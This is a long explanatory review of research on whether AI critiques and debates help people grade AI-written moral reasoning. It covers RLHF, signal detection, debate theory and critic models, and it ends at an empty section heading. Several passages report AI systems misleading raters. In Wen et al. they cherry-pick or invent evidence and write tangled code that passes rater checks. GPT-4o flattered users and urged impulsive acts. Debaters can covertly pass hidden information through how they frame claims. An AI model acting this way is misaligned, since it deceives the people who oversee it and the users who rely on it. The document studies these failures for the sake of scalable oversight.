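# Do AI critiques and debates help people grade AI moral reasoning?

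## The grading problem and the proposed remedy

In AI-assisted grading, one AI system helps a person, called the rater, grade an answer that another AI system wrote. The help may be a critique, a short text that points out alleged faults in the answer, or a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers proposed such help because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers whose mistakes a hurried reader will miss. Most tests of the idea use summaries, computer code, factual claims or puzzles, where somebody knows the right answer. Ethical questions are harder because raters seldom have an answer key for them, and moral prose can please a reader whether or not the argument is sound.

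### What the grades are for

Some grades are used only to measure a model. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a study of language models as moral assistants, people scored how well a model reasoned from an abstract moral value to a specific rule of conduct. A score of 1 meant that the reasoning was flawed or the rule did not follow, and a score of 4 meant that the reasoning was "convincing" and the rule followed intuitively. Because the scale puts flawed and convincing reasoning at opposite ends, graders cannot record that an argument is both.

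A more careful design grades an answer on many separate criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), 13 models wrote scoring rubrics for 500 moral dilemmas. Each rubric had to contain at least 20 criteria weighted from −3 to +3, and none could rely on a named moral theory. One well-written sentence cannot easily determine a grade of that kind. But a rater still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and polished writing can mislead the rater about that too.

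Developers use other grades to train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people grade highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the process in three steps. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high predicted rewards, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. The textbook warns that this process can amplify the raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers, and can increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe.

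Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mechanism. In the most common version of the reward model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Ideal training under the drift penalty then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1, where β is how hard the developers push for reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a sound answer and a smoother but flawed one, and raters prefer the flawed one 60% of the time. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41. With β at 5, training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by 1.5^5, or about 7.6. The model then gives the flawed answer about 88% of the time, well above the 60% rate at which raters prefer it.

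The numbers in that example are invented, but the theorem behind it is general. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with exponentially weighted reward among the original model's answers. Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, but the same algebra covers rhetorical polish or any other trait that one can score. They also point out that optimization only amplifies a bias that is already in the reward. Better grades are therefore a sensible place to intervene.

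In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in real raters. In their main reading task, people had three minutes to consult a long passage, read a model's answer with its supporting argument, and decide which of two options was correct. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, false acceptance (grading a flawed answer as sound) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained models cherry-picked or made up evidence and built consistent arguments around subtle causal fallacies. The direction of the effect matches what the algebra predicts, but its size may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small and the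 time limit was tight.

A commercial case came a year later, when OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this and that the clicks probably contributed. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, then began to withdraw it three days after launch.

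### A flawed answer that reads well

Suppose that a hospital gives a patient the wrong drug, that the drug does no harm, and that someone asks a model whether the hospital has to tell the patient. The model answers:

> A hospital need not tell a patient about a harmless drug error, because respect for the patient means sparing them distress.

The answer is flawed because it invokes respect for the patient to justify withholding information the patient may want. It makes no false factual claims. It is brief and kind, and it appeals to a value nearly everyone holds, so a rater with many answers to grade could easily pass it.

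The fault is in the reasoning, whether or not the conclusion is right. Someone might defend the hospital's silence on other grounds, but that would be a different argument and would need its own grade. Here, an answer is persuasive but flawed when readers find it convincing even though its reasoning contains an error they would reject if they saw it. Any remedy therefore has a fairly modest task, because the helper only has to get the rater to notice the error and doesn't have to give the rater new values.

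### From one critique to a debate

In unaided grading, the rater reads the question and the answer, then accepts or rejects the answer or gives it a score. Every form of help has to improve on this baseline.

Adding one critique changes the grading procedure only slightly. A model, called the critic, reads the answer and lists its alleged faults. The rater reads both the answer and the critique before grading. Nobody replies to the critic, so the rater has to work out alone whether each alleged fault is real.

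Consultancy also uses a single AI, but experimenters tell it which answer to argue for, commonly the wrong one half of the time. The judge reads the consultant's case and sometimes gets to ask it questions. A consultant told to argue that the hospital answer is flawed will produce something much like a critique, but unlike a critic, it isn't allowed to report finding nothing wrong. Consultancy is the usual comparison for debate because it also gives the judge AI arguments and information. If judges do better with debate, the likely reason is the presence of an opponent.

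A rater can also read two independently written arguments, one that the answer is sound and one that it is flawed. This removes the one-sidedness of consultancy, but the rater still has to find the weak point in each argument because neither author has responded to the other.

Multi-round debate adds the replies:

1. Both debaters see the question and the answer under review.
2. One takes the position that the answer is sound, the other that it is flawed.
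3. They take turns, and each can attack what the other has just written.
4. After a set number of turns the judge reads the transcript and picks a winner. In some versions the judge may ask questions along the way.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winner gains what the loser loses.

The debaters could argue about whether the hospital may stay silent or about whether the answer's reasoning is sound. A judge might reach the right verdict on the hospital's duty without examining the sentence about respect, so a debate meant to improve grades for reasoning has to address the reasoning.

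### The origin of debate and its central assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the remedy. It starts by ordering tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform others, but they can judge the results. In still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to detect, but a system might be trained to point them out. An alleged flaw may be mistaken, though, and so may the objection to it. A single critique is one step in this series, and debate is the series carried to its limit.

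In their game, each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a person decides who gave the most true and useful information. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Experiments usually assign the sides instead, which lets researchers check whether the honest side wins.

The case for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who lies will lose to a competent opponent, so training debaters to win will favour honesty. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

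The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with the theory of computation. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are a certain number of primes below some enormous number, too many for a judge to count. She also states the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half again, and so on down to a single number, which the judge can check. A judge with limited (polynomial) computing time can settle problems in the class NP by checking proposed answers, and problems in PSPACE, a class widely believed to be much larger, by watching a debate with perfect play.

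The paper's experiment also had little to do with ethics. Two debater programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

In both cases a fact can settle the dispute, since a number is either prime or not and a revealed pixel cannot be false. It is much less clear what would settle a dispute about respect for a patient. Irving and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They note that one can easily doubt debate on complex moral questions while trusting it to tell cats from dogs, and they ask whether arguments will move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong from the start. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one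 already agrees with its conclusion. They also admit that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, and they rely on the opponent to expose misleading moves.

The word "lie" is also a problem. In the original scheme, judges were supposed to vote automatically against a debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later experiment, relaxed that rule. The rule would catch little in an answer like the hospital's, which misleads without a false statement of fact. For ethics, the central assumption has to become the vaguer claim that exposing a bad moral inference is easier than making one look good, and the prime-counting argument does not support that claim.

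The 2018 argument required the honest debater to carry out an exponential number of computing steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, later designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against an opponent who can carry out exponentially many. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, then identified another weakness. Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, a debater can choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater can use this freedom to convey information about a matter outside the debate, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not test people, but their result is worrying for the grading of moral reasoning because raters of moral arguments are exposed to framing at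 every step.

### The proposal to test debate on people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked psychologists and other social scientists to study whether people are good enough judges. They suggested that people play the debaters as well as the judge, because AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language. The experiments would start with questions whose answers the experimenters knew and move gradually to value-laden ones.

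They expected debate to amplify a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias would reach better verdicts, but one who accepts whatever reinforces the bias would reach worse ones, because debaters would learn to win by reinforcing it. They guessed that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and harms below it, and they said this was intuition.

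Irving and Askell say that in a good test, the experimenters know the true answer, the false answer is plausible, the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge can check some facts. Several of these requirements are hard to meet in ethics. The hospital answer is a single sentence with its error in plain view, so a debater can point to the error but has no hidden fact to reveal. Irving and Askell concede that reliable ground truth (an independently established correct answer) is harder to find for ethical questions, but they suggest a partial solution based on an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés with names randomly chosen to sound white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name should not decide it. Researchers could therefore test whether debate reduces the name's influence without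 settling who should get the job.

They also ran a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judges misunderstood the question and the honest debater never realized it, so the judges picked the lying debater as the honest one. Letting a judge ask questions fixed this in the next debate.

### Counting the errors

The obvious measure of AI help is accuracy, the share of answers that the rater grades correctly. Accuracy combines two kinds of error, false acceptance (grading a flawed answer as sound) and false rejection (grading a sound answer as flawed), so it can hide cases where help reduces one by increasing the other.

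Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a rater's discernment from a rater's general readiness to say yes. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used it to study how people judge true and false headlines, and their formulas carry over directly. Let H be the share of sound answers that the rater accepts and FA the share of flawed answers that the rater accepts. Then

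d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the rater separates sound from flawed answers, apart from any general readiness to accept or reject. The threshold for acceptance is c, and a higher c means a stricter rater.

In a hypothetical example, a rater grades 100 answers, 50 sound and 50 flawed, under three conditions. Without help, the rater accepts 45 of the sound answers and 30 of the flawed ones, so H is 0.90 and FA is 0.60. This gives d' = 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03. The other rows use the same calculation.

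| Condition | Sound accepted (of 50) | Flawed accepted (of 50) | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 45 | 30 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Discriminating critic | 44 | 15 | 79% | 1.70 | −0.33 |
| Critic that only spreads doubt | 30 | 15 | 65% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Both critics halve false acceptance, from 30 flawed answers to 15, so a developer who tracked only that number would think them equally good. But the discriminating critic leads the rater to reject only one more sound answer, while the critic that only spreads doubt leads the rater to reject 15 more and lowers sensitivity below the unaided level. Accuracy stays the same with the doubting critic despite this harm, because the rater catches 15 more flawed answers and rejects 15 more sound ones. Accuracy also depends on the mix of sound and flawed answers. If 90 of the 100 answers were sound and the rater kept the same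 rates, accuracy would be 85% without help and 61% with the doubting critic.

This is worse than mere strictness. A rater who kept the original sensitivity of 1.03 and simply raised the threshold until only 15 flawed answers got through would still accept about 35 sound ones, for an accuracy of about 70%. With the doubting critic the rater accepts 30. So part of the loss comes from a higher threshold and part from poorer discernment. (With only 100 answers, each d' carries a standard error of almost 0.3, so a real experiment would need many more judgments to establish differences like these.)

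Two further measurements matter for moral questions. In a study of 274 Americans, Hubeny and colleagues computed the threshold c separately for headlines that suited a person's politics and those that did not, and found it was lower for the congenial headlines by 0.66 on average. The same split would show whether a critique improves a rater's discernment or only overcomes the rater's prior belief, the view held before reading any AI argument. The other measurement is over-reliance, which means following AI help when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it. Totals alone cannot reveal its full extent, so an experimenter has to pick out the cases in which the critic was wrong and compare the rater's grades there with unaided grades of the same answers.

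The online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, which are meant to teach players to spot misinformation, offer a parallel to the doubting critic. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of the games with signal detection methods. They found that where the true and fake news items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true from fake. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such games improve discernment or only make people more sceptical of all news.

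## How people rate moral arguments written by AI

To count false acceptances, researchers need to know in advance which answers are flawed. Psychologists who study moral writing by AI have usually asked the easier question of which text people prefer when they don't know that a machine wrote one of the two.

### Blind comparisons with students

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues gave 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Half of the acts were moral offences, such as armed robbery, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, an undergraduate wrote one passage and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the other. The procedure favoured the students in one respect, because the researchers picked the best answers from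 a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first attempt at each question. They did not mention AI at this stage, and only seven participants guessed that a machine was involved.

For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more, and they could state no preference. GPT-4's lead on a question is the number of pairs in which a participant chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student, so it ranges from −10 to 10. The median lead was 3 for intelligence, 2 for rationality and agreement, and 1 for trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being the better person. There was no reliable difference in compassion, emotionality or bias. GPT-4's overall advantage was greater for moral offences than for breaches of convention.

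Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large (r = 0.64). That statistic reflects how consistently people favored GPT-4, but they did not favor it by much. For example, if someone agreed with GPT-4 in six pairs and with the student in four, GPT-4 has a lead of 2.

It is hard to tell why participants rated GPT-4's passages higher. Its passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked GPT-4 to be brief. After the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants identified it more than half the time. About 70% then named length as a difference they had noticed, and as many named word choice. A reply in the same journal, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's advantage to style.

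But GPT-4 may also have reasoned better in places. In the robbery scenario, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passer-by at gunpoint. The student wrote that the man had hurt his victim and robbed a hard-working person, none of which the scenario states. GPT-4 wrote about the threat to the victim's life and his right to safety. Careful readers may have preferred GPT-4's passage for that reason.

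A high rating does not show that an argument was flawed. Aharoni and colleagues did not check the passages for errors of reasoning, and hardly anyone would dispute that armed robbery is wrong. Their experiment therefore supports the claim that the arguments were persuasive, but not that they were flawed.

### Comparisons with a professional ethicist

A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and three colleagues set a much higher standard than undergraduates by comparing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.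 In an earlier part of the study, participants also rated a GPT model's explanations slightly higher than those of ordinary people.

In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged skepticism about such results because the column's questions are so difficult. His worry is fair. A lay reader may be unable to tell a good answer to a hard question from one that only sounds good, and using a panel of 900 does not solve that problem.

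In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's. They recruited lay people, MBA students, and a small panel of academics and clergy. They used 20 columns published after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have learned Appiah's answers in training, and showed it one of his replies as a guide to style. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). When participants had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

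The gap is smaller than Dillion's results would suggest. Matching the style may have removed part of the AI's advantage, but the model and the rating questions also differed, so the cause is unclear. The expert panel chose GPT-4's advice in 55.5% of cases, so there is no sign that expertise made people prefer Appiah's. But only 11 experts made these choices, and the data are compatible with a clear preference either way.

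All these ratings were blind, whereas people who grade AI answers for a living usually know that an AI wrote them. Meincke and colleagues tested whether knowing the source matters in a second experiment with 642 people. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred to hear from a human expert. Among people who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% favoured the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Labels therefore reduced support for the AI, but by much less than reading the advice increased it.

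Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar prejudice. They collected verdicts and justifications on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older OpenAI models, then asked 153 other people whether they agreed and who they thought the author was. These raters agreed more with the humans on non-moral questions. They agreed more with the AI on "personal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, although this held reliably only for the newer of the two models. Regardless of who had written the text, they agreed with it less when they believed an AI had.

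Typos, length and first-person pronouns influenced these guesses about authorship but had no direct association with agreement. This complicates the explanation based on style, because polish may affect agreement partly by changing who readers think wrote the argument. That effect would not occur for raters who already know the author is an AI.

### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

These findings don't show whether the arguments were sound. Maximilian Maier, whose team tested language models on moral dilemmas, warned in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that compelling advice is not necessarily sound. His team found that models exaggerate the human preference for inaction over action and have a bias between the words "yes" and "no" that people do not share. A rater who reads one answer at a time would have trouble noticing either bias, because they show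 up only across many questions.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious attempt to examine the reasoning behind the prose. They gave 13 language models six classic dilemmas, including one about whether a doctor should tell the truth, and collected more than 600 responses. Another model then assigned each response to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at stages 1 and 2 reason from punishment and self-interest, at stages 3 and 4 from social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 from abstract principles.

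The AI judge placed 86% of the responses at stages 5 and 6 and 10% at stage 4. According to the paper, only about 20% of human reasoning is at stages 5 and 6, and roughly 50% is at stage 4. Even the smallest model's responses averaged stage 5.17. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference.

Kasat and colleagues then compared the reasons with the recommended actions. The two mostly went together (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The researchers call this "moral decoupling". They suggest that training has taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without doing the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

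If that is right, raters will struggle, because they mostly have only the language to judge by. But there are several reasons to doubt that the data show it. Kohlberg's scheme classifies reasons, and the same choice can rest on reasons from very different stages. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Someone may oppose the theft out of fear of prison or on a principle about property. A "stage 4 action" with a "stage 6 reason" is therefore not a contradiction in itself. To find a real contradiction, a reader has to check whether the specific reason given supports the specific action, as with the hospital answer's appeal to respect.

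The scoring is also open to question. Denser and syntactically more complex responses tended to receive higher stages, so the AI judges may have been grading writing style rather than moral reasoning. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their judges were trained with RLHF, that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what such training rewards, and that human annotators have not yet checked the classifications. They also treat the models' steady stage scores across dilemmas as a sign that the models aren't reasoning, but a philosopher who always argued from principle would get steady scores too.

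### Arguments that change moral views

A persuasive text may change what people think about a moral question, as well as how they rate the text. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles (some acts are wrong no matter how much good they do), and the other from utilitarian principles (the best act is the one with the best overall outcome). Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, exchanging two or three messages on each, and then gave their own verdicts.

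In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces the better outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten the harm does too little good to be worth it, and both theories reject it. A method called process dissociation uses this contrast to estimate a person's utilitarian inclination U and deontological inclination D separately:

U = P(reject harm, theories agree) − P(reject harm, theories conflict)

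D = P(reject harm, theories conflict) / (1 − U)

Take an invented participant who rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where the theories agree and in five of the ten where they conflict. Then U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and D is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If a conversation with the utilitarian chatbot cut those five rejections to three, U would rise to 0.6 while D would slip only to 0.75. (Someone who gives the utilitarian answer every time has a U of 1, which leaves D undefined, and the researchers excluded such people.)

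In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. The table shows the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Inclination, and the group in which it was higher | Right after the conversation | Two weeks later |
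|---|---|---|
| Deontological (deontological chatbot) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian (utilitarian chatbot) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are big effects for a few messages per dilemma, and more than half of each gap remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But participants saw the same 20 dilemmas again, so they may have repeated the verdicts they remembered giving.

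The second study had 274 participants and added a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination (d = 0.77) and this time also lowered utilitarian inclination (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination (d = 0.67) and had no significant effect on deontological inclination. The second study had no follow-up, so all the evidence on persistence comes from the first study, which had no group without AI.

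Participants also rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not been set up to argue about, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. In a statistical analysis that traced effects through the shift in moral inclination, the deontological chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11, while the utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect. This evidence is weaker because the experimenters randomly assigned the conversations but not the shifts in inclination, so something else could have caused both the shifts and the policy views.

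The two chatbots argued in opposite directions, and both persuaded people. If a dilemma in which the theories conflict has a correct answer, one of the chatbots persuaded people while arguing against it. This result comes closer than any preference rating to showing that people accept AI moral arguments whether or not they are right. But a wrong conclusion is different from a flawed argument, and Lyu and colleagues did not assess the chatbots' reasoning. They also did not include a human persuader, so the chatbots' effects cannot be compared with a skilled person's.

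### Approval without correctness

The clearest evidence that people can approve of wrong answers comes from tasks with an answer key. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, RLHF raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by about 24 percentage points. Their programming task is a stricter test because the raters could run the code.

A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. Raters in a pilot had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues approximated human approval by training the model to pass just the two easiest official tests. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct.

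After training, approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed. The students misjudged 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3%. On problems that the model failed both before and after training, they wrongly accepted 47.9% of its programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors did not come from less effort. But the programs had become more tangled and harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test that a student thought to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

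*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on part of this. Its review of the code found that the reading task was nearly impossible for the model. The software cut each story so short that 86–88% of the questions no longer had an answer in the text. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

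Chandna and colleagues repaired these faults in one of the two reading set-ups, switched to a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the older base model or some other detail of the set-up must have contributed to it.

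The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. Still, in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* (2025), they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied there that many developers cut texts this way, and that they themselves had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate raters with no time to check a long source.

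The critique makes a convincing case that the reading results don't show that ordinary RLHF, competently done, teaches models to mislead. But people did accept more of the wrong answers and programs, however the model came to write them. That finding is still useful for studying whether AI critiques can protect raters from persuasive mistakes.

The diagnosis may also apply to ethics. On Chandna and colleagues' account, the model turned to persuasion because its reward could not distinguish a right answer from a plausible one. That is a flaw in a reading task, but it could be the normal condition for moral questions, where raters seldom have an answer key. The analogy has limits, because the faulty inference in the hospital answer is on the page, and raters don't need a missing story to spot it. An experiment could test whether they do spot it.

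### False acceptance of moral answers

None of the moral studies described here measured false acceptance. They recorded which text people preferred, how useful they found it, whether they agreed with it and whether it changed their verdicts. To measure false acceptance, a researcher would have to include answers with a known error in the reasoning and count how many people accepted them.

For the hospital example, one group of raters could grade the original answer, and another could grade a version with the same conclusion, length and kindly tone but with reasons that support the conclusion. Specialists would first have to agree on which version contains the error, perhaps using a scoring rubric. The shares of raters who passed the original and revised versions would give FA and H, which could then be used to calculate d'. Without such figures, it is unknown how often raters accept flawed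 moral arguments unaided, or how much a critique could reduce that rate.

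## AI critiques of summaries and computer code

Two OpenAI studies, one on summaries in 2022 and one on computer code in 2024, established the practice of giving raters AI-written critiques. The models they used are now obsolete, but researchers still use their methods and face most of the same problems. In both studies, raters had something to check a critique against, which people who grade moral answers mostly lack.

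### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied summaries that cover one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the story took place in the video game Minecraft, but the summary placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the game.

The researchers trained the critic by imitation, fine-tuning a language model on more than 15,000 critiques in which contractors described the faults in model-written summaries. The same model also learned to write summaries and to predict whether people would find any fault in a summary and whether they would find a critique helpful.

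In the main experiment, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary and graded the summary from 1 to 7. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The model wrote some of the summaries, and contractors wrote others as well as they could. For the rest, contractors deliberately hid a serious flaw in the summary and recorded what it was.

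Raters who saw AI critiques listed about 50% more faults. That increase alone is weak evidence that the critiques helped, because a rater who sees eight complaints may adopt bad ones. The misleading summaries provide a better test, because the people who wrote them could check whether a rater had found the hidden flaw and whether the other complaints were valid.

| Measure | Without help | With AI critiques |
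|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model's summaries: rater found some fault | 54% | 78% |
| Model's summaries: average grade out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of valid critiques barely changed, so raters probably did not adopt the suggestions blindly. But they wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary by these figures. Even with help, raters missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. Most of the extra faults they found were minor, and many were omissions.

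Saunders and colleagues also compared five models of different strength. The stronger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault. Raters judged fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be free of flaws, compared with more than 30% of the strongest models'. This offers some hope that critiques will keep improving as answers do. But the trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as arithmetic, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. Their best model's critiques were still clearly less helpful than those written by people.

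### Detecting a fault without putting it into words

A critic can only help a rater with faults that it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities on a single scale, the quality of the answers that each one yields:

- **Generating.** The model writes one answer, and the researchers measure its average quality.
- **Detecting.** The model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one that it rates less likely to contain a fault.
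- **Articulating.** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the fault is, and the researchers keep the answer with the milder fault.

If detecting yields better answers than articulating, the model's predictions draw on something missing from its critiques. Detecting did better on summaries, and the gap stayed about the same size as the models grew. Among artificial tasks, where a program could check the critiques, detecting did better on a logic puzzle, but articulating did better on adding six-digit numbers and on a reading test. One likely reason for the reversal is that a critic can guess at faults without penalty, because the checker throws out wrong guesses.

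A model might detect a fault without articulating it because some judgments are reliable but hard to explain, as when people tell a cat from a dog at a glance. A prediction may also rest on something that isn't a fault. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a contractor's writing style and predict errors because that contractor often makes mistakes. The gap between detecting faults and articulating them therefore doesn't prove that a model is hiding what it has found.

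The gap still matters because a rater cannot check a warning that comes without an explanation. If a model gave the hospital answer a low score without explaining that sparing a patient distress is different from respecting the patient, the rater would have to take the score on trust. Saunders and colleagues also worry that if developers train models by rewarding answers that raters cannot fault even with a critic's help, they may end up favouring answers with flaws that the critic cannot explain.

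AI critics can also catch bugs that a classifier misses, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. Among the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to bring out everything a model can find.

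### A critic trained on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues called their critic CriticGPT. It belonged to the GPT-4 family, and they trained it with RLHF instead of imitation. That required people to say which critiques were good, and contractors struggled to tell whether a critique had missed something important or whether an obscure complaint was right. The researchers solved this by planting bugs:

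1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and records an explanation of it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. (The researchers did not enforce this strictly.)
3. The contractor, who knows where the bug is, ranks several critiques of the altered program.
4. The researchers train a reward model on the rankings and use it to train the critic.

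When contractors had a description of a planted bug, they agreed with each other much more about which critique was better. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests.

The researchers then compared CriticGPT with contractors who reviewed code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's training data, which are easier for people to find, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

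McAleese and colleagues blame the human reviewers' results mainly on their short reviews, then on gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, and then on the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could outperform the models. But typical paid reviewers are the relevant comparison for grading, because they produce the training data.

### Catching more bugs and inventing more

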